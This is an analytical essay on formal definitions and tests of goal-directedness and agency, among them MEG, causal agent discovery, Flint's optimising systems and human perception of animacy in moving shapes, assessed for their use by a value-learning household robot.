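MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind pushes the agent one extra square upwards with a probability of 0.3. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

One experiment tested policies that acted at random a fixed fraction of the time. The score for the true reward was 2.4 with 10% random moves, 0.20 with 50%, and below 0.01 from 70% on. The experiment also used a small neural network to search for the utility function over the squares that best predicted the behaviour. The scores for the functions it found also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 to about 0.1.

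The drop is a good sign. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is more worrying, because it means that some other utility function predicted the behaviour far better than the reward behind it did. This is probably because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones in the model MEG uses, while random slips are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. A value learner that adopted the best-scoring goal would not have adopted the one that produced the behaviour, though the two goals might recommend similar moves.

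The other experiment made the goal easier by adding goal squares, and measured the optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls by about half, apart from a small rise at the end. As with g, the more policies do well by a goal, the less it means that this one did. The best goal found stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy. (In the first row the search did worse than the true reward, presumably because it got stuck. MacDermott and colleagues promise only a lower bound.)

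A household robot is rather likely to make this mistake. An adult who would be happy with any of four chairs sits in the nearest one every evening. The best-scoring goal for her is sitting in that particular chair, so the robot guards it from the dog.

### Bottle caps and livers

A bottle cap is a well-known counterexample to measures that compare a system with chance. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* considers definitions under which a system optimises something when that thing goes much better than it would if the system were absent or acted at random. A cap on a bottle of water meets these definitions, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is just a rigid object, and the optimiser is whoever designed it. Filan credits the example to the AI researcher Abram Demski.

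Whether g leads to this mistake depends on what else the cap could have done. If its only policy is to stay in place, every random policy does equally well, so g is zero, and subtracting the length of the goal makes the score negative. If the alternatives include all the other shapes the same plastic could take, hardly any of them would hold the water, so g is large. MEG likewise is zero if the cap has one option, but if the observer assumes it has two, on and off, MEG is 0.69 nats, the same as for the perfect mouse. Neither formula specifies which set of options to use, and that choice is part of what Abel and colleagues call the frame.

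Filan doesn't find the cap example entirely compelling, since one can reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than any goal does. He therefore adds a more complicated example, his liver. Without it he couldn't earn money, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. So the liver does extremely well by the goal of a large bank balance, but it still seems wrong to say that it is optimising for that.

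One commenter on the post suggested that the definition needs a notion of mediation, because the liver affects the bank balance only through health. MacDermott and colleagues have a theorem about mediation. If a system influences one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the final one. The liver is therefore at least as goal-directed towards health as towards money. But the theorem doesn't lower the liver's score for money, and the same result is a problem when a person wants the intermediate thing only as a means to the final one. An adult who phones for a taxi to catch a train can look at least as goal-directed towards the taxi as towards the train, so a robot trying to help might deliver the taxi after the train has gone.

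These measures can also miss a goal that a system has. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan constructs optimisers that fail the test by adapting Frankfurt cases from the philosophy of moral responsibility, in which someone acts by choice but couldn't really have done otherwise. Suppose the adult switches on the boiler because she is cold, but a timer would have switched it on at the same moment if she hadn't. The room gets equally warm whatever she does, so g and MEG are both zero for warmth, though she plainly wants it.

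A value learner can lower a system's score by helping it. If a robot feeds an infant on schedule whether or not it cries, crying no longer affects whether the infant is fed, and the infant's score for food drops to zero. A robot that kept recalculating these scores could conclude that the infant has no preferences, because the robot had been feeding it reliably.

Filan thinks the solution is a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that one could recognise an optimiser by reading its source code, without running it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed such a definition. *Defining optimization*, an undated page on agent foundations research, also says that the field has no accepted formal definition of optimisation.

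### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) deals with the cap without asking what it might have done instead. He defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from any configuration in a broad set, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at the same answer. Another is a sealed building site with builders, materials and a blueprint. If somebody knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it the next day. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

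The bottle cap fails this definition. Its target set, water inside the bottle, is no smaller than its basin, and a water molecule moved outside doesn't tend to return. This seems to me the right kind of reason to exclude a cap, because a cap keeps things as they are but never restores them after a disturbance. A reply to Filan's post had made a similar point using a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would keep the water in under many kinds of attack.

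Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimises. In Flint's view, the person and the surrounding economy form an optimising system, and the question is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. That may be sound physics, but it doesn't tell a value learner which part of the system has preferences. For example, the adult, the thermostat and the heated room together tend towards 20 degrees, but the learner still needs to know which of them would mind if the room got colder.

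The definition of an optimising system is also broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a tree, which sprouts again after somebody cuts it down. Flint treats the differences between such systems as matters of degree. A ball with a robot looking after it is more robust than a ball alone, because the robot can lift it over a barrier. He also asks how easily a tiny physical change could give a system a new target while leaving it equally robust, and suggests that this might come close to the idea of an agent. Changing a few memory cells redirects the robot, whereas redirecting a tree means altering the genes in all its cells. But turning a dial redirects a thermostat, so a thermostat would also score highly on this measure.

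Kosoy's review of Flint's essay points out that learning is also missing. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Unless we require this ability, Kosoy argues, we have to say that runaway global warming is optimising for heat. The requirement would probably also exclude the thermostat, which would keep switching in the same way if somebody connected it to a cooler.

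### Which goal gets the credit

Even when these scores correctly indicate that a system has a goal, they can indicate the wrong one. MEG, for example, gives the same score to a system that does as badly as possible by a utility function as to one that does as well as possible. A dog that always keeps away from the vacuum cleaner gets the highest possible score for the goal of reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this happens because MEG measures how unlikely the performance is to be accidental, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. They propose making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. This form of the problem doesn't arise with g, because nearly every random policy does at least as well as a system that minimises U.

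The repair is easy to make, and a value learner should adopt it. It assumes that creatures do better than chance by their own standards, which is usually true.

MEG also fails when the goal can include the system's own actions, because with a rich enough choice of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing exactly the actions it produces. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the goal and scoring only their effects, such as where the mouse ends up. This works for a mouse, but a chatbot's actions are its text, and they concede that it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. One would have to score the text's effect on the reader instead, and probably include the user's instructions among the variables, since the goals of a system that follows instructions, if it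 has any, change with those instructions.

An observer who scores only selected effects has to select the right ones. If the robot records temperatures and positions but not smells, a dog tracking a scent around the garden looks aimless. MacDermott and colleagues answer that MEG measures the evidence that a given set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goals. This is a fair reply for a scientist, who can measure something else. But a robot that has to decide soon whether the dog has preferences may well conclude from a low score that it doesn't.

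Kosoy's g avoids choosing variables by allowing any computable utility function and penalizing it for its length. But the penalty may be too small if "a random policy" means that all sequences of actions are equally likely. Suppose a system's complete mechanism takes 100 bits to describe. The system makes a series of two-way choices, only half of which matter to its real goal, and that goal takes 20 bits to state. After N choices, the real goal scores N/2 − 20, while the goal "act exactly as this mechanism acts" scores about N − 100. At 100 choices, the real goal scores 30 and the copied mechanism scores 0. Their scores are equal at 160 choices, and at 1,000 the copied mechanism scores 900 and the real goal 480.

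For the adult, the mechanism is her brain, and the highest-scoring goal could be to act exactly as this brain would. That requires her to have made enough choices, and how many are enough depends on how many bits it takes to describe a brain, which nobody knows. If she has made enough, the robot will conclude that she wants to do whatever she does, including smoking the cigarette, and more observation will only increase its confidence. The same measure would also give a clock a very high score for the goal of ticking.

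Drawing the random policies from a prior that favours short programs fixes this. The 100-bit mechanism then has a probability of about 2^−100 however long it runs, so g can't rise much above 100 bits, and the 100 bits needed to describe the goal of copying the mechanism cancel that out. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) develops the closely related length-based score. Kosoy interprets it as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency, and shows that the contrived goal of following the policy typically gains nothing.

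The last section raised the worry that a short planning program could replace any agent, which would cap such a score. Kosoy answers that the score has no cap, because the ideal planner considers every computable environment at once and no program can match that. I find the mathematical argument convincing, but it removes the cap by making the score impossible to calculate.

It also leaves open how firmly the score picks out one goal. Kosoy accepts that a rock has no canonical utility function, and hopes that the inferred function becomes more stable as a system becomes more agentic. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectures that the function is essentially unique for ideal agents. The conjecture is false as stated, although other versions may hold. People are far from ideal agents, so even a correct version might not let a value learner work out what an actual person wants.

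Finally, a MEG score depends on the circumstances in which it is measured. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. A spurious goal, such as reaching the nearest chair, can also predict behaviour well while it coincides with the real one, then fail when somebody moves the chair. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking at how behaviour changes under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

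## Testing whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects

A rock that blocks a pipe by accident can pass a compression test, but Kenton and colleagues point out that it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Water would get past it, whereas a plumber who wanted the pipe blocked would fetch a bigger rock.

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. For instance, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The firm chose its original price because of the effect on profit, and a rock has no such reason for what it does.

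Unlike a compression test or a measure of goal-directedness, a causal test depends on what the system would do in circumstances nobody has observed. The observer therefore has to create those circumstances or know enough about the system to work out what it would do in them.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

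A mouse that chooses right can find the cheese in two ways. It can go right when the cheese is there, or slip left when the cheese is on the left. The probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds in the remaining 0.30 of cases. The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), here 0.4. Right is better if p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left is better if one is above and the other below. If either equals one half, the choice makes no difference.

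| Change | p | q | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | left |
| Ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | left |
| Both of these changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | right |
| Ice somewhat more slippery | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.54 | right |

Kenton and colleagues write in their online summary of the work that the mouse will adapt if it knows the ice has become more slippery. By the arithmetic above, this is true only if the mouse now slips more than half the time. If an experimenter made the ice only a little more slippery, or reversed the ice and the cheese together, a perfectly rational mouse would keep going right, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it has no preferences.

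With the right change, though, one binary choice is enough to reveal an agent, which it never is in the agents-and-devices test.

### Mechanisms and terminal edges

The mouse can only adapt to a change if it has a chance to find out about it. If the experimenter picks the mouse up once and puts it in the left square, it is too late for the mouse to choose differently. The experimenter has changed an object-level variable, one that takes a value in a single run, like the mouse's choice, its final position or whether it gets the cheese.

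Behind each object-level variable is a mechanism variable, which fixes how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanisms here are the chance of slipping, the distribution of the cheese and the mouse's own policy. A mechanism intervention changes one of these in every run. The experimenter might put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten from now on, wait until the mouse's behaviour settles, and then see what its policy has become. (Strictly, Kenton and colleagues note, measuring the policy exactly would take infinitely many runs.)

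They draw an arrow, or edge, from one mechanism to another if changing the first changes the second. The mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the cheese, so each has an arrow to the policy. But the mouse presumably cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. To check this, the experimenter can cut the link between position and cheese, for example by tossing a coin after each run to decide whether the mouse gets cheese. A mouse that wants only cheese will then stop adapting to the ice.

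Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after W has lost its effects on everything else in the model.
2. V's mechanism stops responding once V itself has lost its effects.

The first condition identifies what a system wants for its own sake. The arrow from the cheese meets this condition, unlike the arrow from the ice. The second condition excludes responses that would happen whether or not they achieved anything. For example, it excludes a thermostat switching on more often in a colder winter. This could look like adaptation, but the thermostat would switch on at least as often with the boiler disconnected.

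### From experiments to a list of agents

The discovery procedure starts from a list of variables, each with its mechanism. The experimenter takes two of them, holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second's probabilities change. If they do in any setting of the others, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. After testing every pair in both directions, the experimenter makes the cuts described above to find which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

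A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, so a graph without terminal arrows has no agents. In the example, the mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the mouse's position is neither.

A value learner can use these labels to learn what a system cares about, but not what it wants. A mouse that hated cheese would also reverse its choice when the cheese moved, but in the opposite direction. The learner has to look at the policy to find out whether the mouse likes or hates cheese.

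The procedure can also find more agents than an observer would expect. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an actor-critic system, a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. A change in how actions affect the world alters the critic's predictions, and the actor's choices change only because those predictions do. The procedure therefore identifies two agents, an actor whose goal is high predictions and a critic whose goal is accurate ones. A coarser model of the same machine contains one agent, whose goal is reward. A robot instructed to satisfy every agent would serve one or two of them, depending on which variables it chose to model the machine.

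### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. One is that every group of connected decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent, and another is that only decisions adapt in the way that terminal arrows indicate. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way, which is easy in a simulation but impossible in a house.

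A fourth assumption excludes unmotivated switches by requiring the agent to always pick the same policy when several are equally good. The procedure depends on this assumption because cutting a choice off from its effects makes all the options equally good. Suppose an adult walks to work by either of two routes and sometimes changes for variety. If she still switches after the experimenter has arranged for the route to make no difference, her switching can look like a response that never depended on its effects. The procedure then drops her choice of route from the list of decisions.

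For people, the most doubtful assumption is that agents respond optimally to every possible set of mechanism interventions. An adult violates this assumption if she flicks a light switch during a power cut even though she knows the power is off.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives an idea of how much an agent must know to adapt when its actions have different effects. Richens and Everitt consider agents that are told about a change and must then act well without retraining. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, an observer who knows the agent's best policy under every such change can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. The agent must therefore have learned that model, in the sense that its policies contain the same information. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all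 the patients have received some treatment. To make good decisions from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

By this standard, an adult would need a correct model of her boiler, windows and insulation to respond optimally to every change in her heating, and few people have one. She could instead relearn what to do after each change, as the mouse does, but that takes many runs every time.

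The same work suggests that near-optimal behaviour may be good enough for some purposes. Richens and Everitt show that when an agent's regret (the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible) is small, errors in the reconstructed model grow only in proportion to it. Their theorems cover only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as a diagnosis, so they exclude the mouse, whose choice moves it towards the cheese. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to such cases.

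The procedure requires less if the aim is only to avoid missing an agent. According to Kenton and colleagues, it will find a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about, or a step on the way to it, and if this matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. Some available intervention must also change the agent's best policy, and it must be made in a way that lets the agent respond. Under these weaker conditions, the procedure may also label things as decisions that aren't.

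### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose somebody replaces a house's heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat as it is. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on and the room gets colder. The thermostat never adapts, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have designed it to switch on when the room is warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the combination is an agent.

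They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The policy itself usually isn't an agent once training ends and it is frozen. They think this shows that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

This test leaves open whose goal a value learner has found. If a thermostat's actions had different effects, its designers would change how it works, because they want to sell a device that keeps rooms at the temperature the owner chooses. The test therefore supports attributing a goal to the designers, or to the designers and the thermostat together, but gives no reason to attribute it to the thermostat on its own. A robot that did so would also risk counting the same wish twice. If an adult set the dial to 20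 degrees, the robot would count her wish once as hers and again as the thermostat's.

Extending the idea to evolution makes the problem worse. When a reader of the online summary asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, Kenton and colleagues compared it to the thermostat. On their view, evolution in another environment would have produced another reflex, so the decision behind it was evolution's. An infant's inborn crying would pass the test for the same reason. But the goal found this way would be something like leaving descendants, and a value learner that tried to satisfy that goal would look after the baby poorly.

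The same reply suggests a category of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from whatever produced them. Humans belong to it because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and ants probably don't quite. The idea was only half-developed, but it is the better starting point for a value learner. The learner should test each system by itself, with changes that the system could learn about, and treat evidence about its makers as evidence about its makers. (Whether a designed goal can also belong to the artefact depends on what turns a goal into a preference.)

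A trained policy should also be tested separately from its training, because it may pursue a goal that merely coincided with reward during training. Because training adapts to whatever earns reward, testing the two together would reveal the reward and not this other goal.

### Models that adapt with frozen weights

The conclusion about frozen policies needs revising for language models, because their behaviour can change while their weights stay fixed. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes networks that get better at a new task as their context, the text or data they have received so far, grows, although their parameters never change. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) treats the policy of such a model as depending on both its weights and a growing record of past attempts and rewards, so the policy changes after each attempt. The household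 chatbot could therefore pass the causal test even without its training process.

Researchers now measure whether particular models pass this test. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave language models 28 software tools with meaningless names, so the models had to find out by trial and error what each one did. In one condition they reassigned some of the names between tasks so that the same command had a different effect, which is very close to the intervention in the definition. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes both with and without the reassignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 45% of the episodes when the names stayed the same and none when they changed. Many models kept testing hypotheses that no longer held, or started over instead of using what they already knew to work out the new names.

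Starting again is inefficient but still counts as adapting, whereas holding on to a refuted hypothesis does not. However, it would be strange to conclude that Claude Sonnet 5 has preferences and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks them, since both were plainly trying to complete the same tasks, in whatever sense such models try to do anything. The difference between them seems to be skill.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) helps separate some of the reasons for failing to adapt. The researchers changed the software environment of seven models while keeping the goal the same, for example by making a folder read-only when a successful strategy had relied on writing to it. On one set of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 dropped from 97.0% to 74.5% and GPT-OSS-120B from 78.6% to 29.4%. When the instructions disclosed the change but gave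 no advice on how to deal with it, the models recovered a substantial part of the loss. Without being told, they had often come across evidence of the change but failed to work out what was wrong.

A system that has a goal may still carry on as before, just as one without a goal would, because it didn't notice the change or didn't understand it. This is a serious source of under-attribution. The changes that matter most for the test are reversals, like those that make the mouse turn round, and these may be especially easy to miss. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), language models had to notice both that some factors had been replaced by others and that a factor they already knew had started to have the opposite effect. They caught the replacements but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and caught the reversal but missed the replacements in only 4.1%.

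### When the learner merges with the person it serves

An assistance game is a formal model of value learning in which a human and a robot take turns acting, with the shared goal of satisfying the human's preferences. Only the human knows these preferences, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does.

Kenton and colleagues ran their procedure on this game, and it found the correct arrows between the mechanisms but the wrong number of agents. The procedure assigns everything connected by terminal arrows to the same agent, and the human's and robot's decisions all have terminal arrows from the same utility. It therefore reports a single agent that makes all the decisions. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that separate agents have separate utilities.

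This is about the worst way for the test to fail a value learner. The test would have identified a robot with its own purposes as a separate agent, but it merges a robot with its user when the robot does what its designers intended. If that robot then learned preferences from everything the merged agent does, it would treat its own mistakes as evidence of what the adult wants. For example, if it had turned the heating up too far last week, it would have some reason to think that she likes hot rooms.

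The robot can avoid this confusion because it knows which actions are its own. But that doesn't help it tell apart two parents who both want only what is best for the infant, or tell the adult from a chatbot trained to want what she wants.

Kenton and colleagues hope to repair the labelling, perhaps by looking for circles among the decision rules, where each rule depends on the other. In an assistance game, the best way for the human to signal a preference depends on how the robot will interpret the signal, and the best interpretation depends on how the human signals. A single agent that remembers its earlier decisions and what it knew when it made them has no such circle among its own rules. But people forget things, so the best place for someone to hide a spare key depends on where they will later look for it, and the best place to look depends on where they tend to hide things. A labelling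 method based on circles might therefore split a forgetful person into two agents.

The procedure is more useful for examining the learner itself. An earlier analysis concluded that a recommendation system has no incentive to change its users' opinions if its reward is the number of clicks predicted by a model of their original opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the model came from. If developers fitted it to past clicks, a lasting change in how people's opinions respond to content would change the model's predictions and therefore the system's policy. By their definition, a system that adapts to how it influences people is trying to influence them. A value learner that relies on a model fitted to its user's behaviour could have the same problem.

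### Objections to the mechanism variables

MacDermott and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the causal definition, object that it never specifies what makes a variable a mechanism. Their mouse example has the same causal structure as the one on ice, but none of its variables counts as a mechanism. The procedure finds an agent only if the observer relabels some of them as mechanisms, although the two models describe essentially the same mouse. They also object that the definition gives only a yes or no, whereas their own measure gives a degree.

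An appendix to the original work gives a partial answer, which Kenton and colleagues later said they should have emphasised. If a situation repeats, the observer can start from the ordinary variables of each round and treat whatever persists between rounds as a mechanism. For example, a gambler at a slot machine chooses an arm and sees a payout, and the payout in the first round affects the gambler's policy in the second. If the observer leaves the individual rounds out of the model, an arrow remains from the machine's odds to the gambler's policy.

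This test works well for mice and slot machines, which do the same thing repeatedly. A critic of the online summary pointed out that it works less well for people, because someone capable of reflection can change a policy after a single event. An adult who hears once that the stove leaks gas never lights it again. In such cases, we can't clearly separate what happens in one round from what lasts.

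### Finding too much and too little

The rule for drawing arrows can over-attribute preferences when a system's behaviour is inconsistent, because even a small difference in behaviour counts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model, in a maze where it needed a key to open the door on the way to its goal. It picked up the key every time. After they removed the door, which made the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key.

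The large drop suggests that the model treated the key mostly as a means. But a strict reading of the first condition for terminal arrows would make the key a utility, since the model was still somewhat attracted to it after it had lost its purpose. It seems more likely that the model had learned a general association between keys and success than that it valued the key for its own sake.

A habit like hers can also lead to under-attribution, through the second condition. If the robot feeds the infant on schedule, crying no longer brings food. If the infant still cries more when it is hungrier, the procedure classifies the crying as a reflex. That classification may be correct, but the infant wants food whether or not its crying is a reflex.

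Kenton and colleagues give another example of a missed agent, one whose decision affects it only by changing someone else's policy. An infant's smile might please the adult tonight but benefit the infant only as the adult becomes, over several weeks, more willing to get up at night. No chain of ordinary variables leads from the smile to the infant's comfort within a single night, so the procedure treats both as things that just happen.

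Randomness can hide a response completely. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) describes a system that tosses a hidden coin, then copies its input on heads and reverses it on tails. On every occasion, a different input would have produced a different output. But the output is evenly split whatever the input is, so an experimenter who compares overall frequencies, as the discovery procedure requires, will find no effect.

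### Experimenting on people

Even for the mouse, the full procedure is a lot of work. Three object-level variables and three mechanisms make 30 ordered pairs. If each variable had only two settings, the other four could take 16 combinations for each pair, so the experimenter might have to make 480 comparisons. Many would require waiting for the mouse to learn. When asked about the amount of work, Kenton and colleagues guessed that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially. They suggested using fewer, coarser variables and expected that this wouldn't usually hide the presence of an agent, though they had no results to support this.

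With people, the kind of experiment needed is a bigger obstacle than the number of experiments. An intervention reveals an agent only if it affects something the agent cares about and lasts long enough for the agent to learn about it. To find out whether the adult turns the dial to be warm, the robot would have to make the dial do something else for days. To find out whether the infant cries to be fed, it would have to make feeding independent of crying. If a value learner ran these tests on everyone in the house to learn whether they could be harmed, the tests themselves would do them some harm.

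The test is much easier with adults, because the robot can tell them about a change instead of waiting for them to discover it. The robot could also ask what they would do if the dial worked the other way, though their answer would be only indirect evidence of what they would do. Talking does not work with the infant or the dog, and it is least trustworthy with the chatbot, which can describe how an agent would adapt whether or not the chatbot itself would adapt.

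Kenton and colleagues don't expect anyone to run the procedure on a whole environment soon. They see its value as mainly conceptual, and think it helps that the experiment is possible in principle even when nobody can carry it out. A robot could still use changes that happen anyway, such as a power cut or a new boiler, and observe which systems adapt. Kenton and colleagues leave the question of when such observations are enough to future work.

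Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, try to do without experiments. They start from the idea that people understand others by imagining being in their place. Their system takes a reinforcement learning agent trained on one game as a template, and looks for parts of its surroundings that it can predict by adjusting the template. In a 15-by-15 grid, the template had learned to collect food. The system then watched another agent heading for the lower-left edge and a decoy that wandered at random. After 35 episodes, it could imitate the other agent far better than a random walk would, and nearly as well as that agent itself performed.

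This result is promising for a first attempt, but narrow. Kuhn and colleagues assumed that the grid contained an agent, so the system only had to pick up the right pattern of movement and never had to conclude that no agent was there. Observation alone also can't rule out a rock that behaves like an agent by luck. And the template had almost the same architecture as the agent it was used to recognise. They haven't tested what happens as the two become less alike, and in the robot's house everyone except perhaps the chatbot would be less like the template.

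## How people see agents in moving shapes

A value learner could avoid formal tests by copying people's judgments. Its designers would collect thousands of clips of moving things, ask people which clips show something with a purpose, and train a classifier on the answers. People find such questions easy, even when a clip contains no faces, bodies or speech. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied which movements make people see an agent, so we know quite a lot about the mistakes such a classifier would learn.

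### The triangles and the disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes twice. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The experimenters made it by photographing cardboard shapes one small movement at a time.

The experimenters asked the 34 people in the first group only to write down what happened. All but one described animate beings, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical version, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room until the second man lets her out. The remaining person wrote about rectangles and circular motions, but she too had called the large triangle "he" by the end.

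A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons, so it means little that they did. Their descriptions of these persons are more informative. Thirty-five used words like "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 thought the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. They agreed less about why the triangles fought. Half said it was over a woman, 11 blamed the large triangle's character, and one saw an angry mother whose children had come home late.

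The third group, of 44 people, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, though the questions again asked what kind of person each shape was. Their stories varied far more and included a prisoner escaping his executioner and a couple arguing over a child.

The reversed film helps show which cues the viewers used. In the original, the large triangle rushes at the small one and stops on contact, and the small one moves off in the same direction. People see the large triangle hit the small one. When the film runs backwards, people see the small triangle hit the large one, because they take whichever shape moves first to be the cause. But viewers always thought a shape was moving the door, whichever way the film ran, because the shapes also move by themselves and the door never does.

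When shapes move in single file, the movement alone doesn't settle which is acting on which. Of the nine viewers of the reversed film who were definite about this in the scene where the shapes circle the house, four saw the small triangle and the disc chasing the large triangle. The other five saw the large triangle leading them, in one case because it wanted to rent them the house. A robot designed to help the large triangle would have to determine whether it was fleeing the others or leading them.

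Heider and Simmel weren't asking whether the viewers were correct, and the film gives no way to find out. The cardboard shapes want nothing, but somebody arranged their movements, much as somebody designed the thermostat. It tells a single story, and *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many researchers have gone on using the film. The evidence would be weak if people saw agents only because of that story, but much simpler displays produce the same impression.

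### A single dot

Tremoulet and Feldman (2000), in *Perception of Animacy from the Motion of a Single Object*, showed people one small object that changed speed and direction once as it crossed an empty field. The bigger either change was, the more alive the object looked. A rectangle looked more alive when its long side lined up with its direction of motion. A later report, *Motion context and animacy*, replicated the basic result. Schultz and Bülthoff (2013), in *Parametric animacy percept evoked by a single moving dot mimicking natural stimuli*, made a dot look gradually more or less alive by adjusting one property of its motion.

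The usual explanation is that an object which speeds up or turns with nothing touching it seems to have its own source of energy. If so, the impression should weaken when something else could have supplied the energy. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, tested this by changing only what surrounded the moving object. People rated the object as less alive when it appeared to bounce off a rectangle, and as more alive when it seemed to react to a stationary dot in its path. Tremoulet and Feldman conclude that seeing something as alive involves crediting it with at least a minimal mind.

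People seem to apply something like a compression test, though rather crudely, since they stop attributing a goal to a shape when a collision explains its motion. In *Motion context and animacy*, an object that changed course just as it reached a rectangle tended not to look animate, even when it left in a direction that no real bounce would produce. The contact seems to matter more than whether it explains the motion. If the same holds outside the laboratory, an infant who rolls against the sofa and pushes off sideways may look less like an agent than one who turns round in the middle of the floor.

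### Chasing

A drawback of ratings is that no rating of a dot's aliveness is right or wrong. In *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) used a question with a correct answer. They showed people several moving discs and asked whether one was chasing another. In some displays, one disc, the "wolf", was programmed to pursue another, the "sheep".

The experimenters varied what they called chasing subtlety, the largest angle by which the wolf's heading could deviate from the straight line to the sheep. At 0 degrees the wolf always heads directly for the sheep. At 30 degrees it may head anywhere within a 60-degree window centred on the sheep. People detected direct chases well, but they got worse as the subtlety increased, until they failed to notice that the wolf was chasing the sheep.

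A little arithmetic shows how much they were missing. If the wolf picks its heading evenly from the permitted window, its average speed towards the sheep is

(sin θ) / θ

times its full speed, where θ is the subtlety in radians. This is 95% at 30 degrees and still 64% at 90 degrees. A wolf with a subtlety of 90 degrees is therefore a fairly effective hunter, though its path looks aimless.

An observer who recorded the discs' headings could detect the pursuit. At 90 degrees the wolf always heads into the half of the plane that contains the sheep, while a disc moving at random does so half the time. Each independent heading therefore doubles the odds in favour of pursuit, and 20 headings multiply them by about a million. A display of ten discs has 90 possible pairs of wolf and sheep, but dividing by 90 to account for this still leaves the odds more than ten thousand times higher than at the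 start. So a compression test with the right goal on its list would easily find an agent that people overlook.

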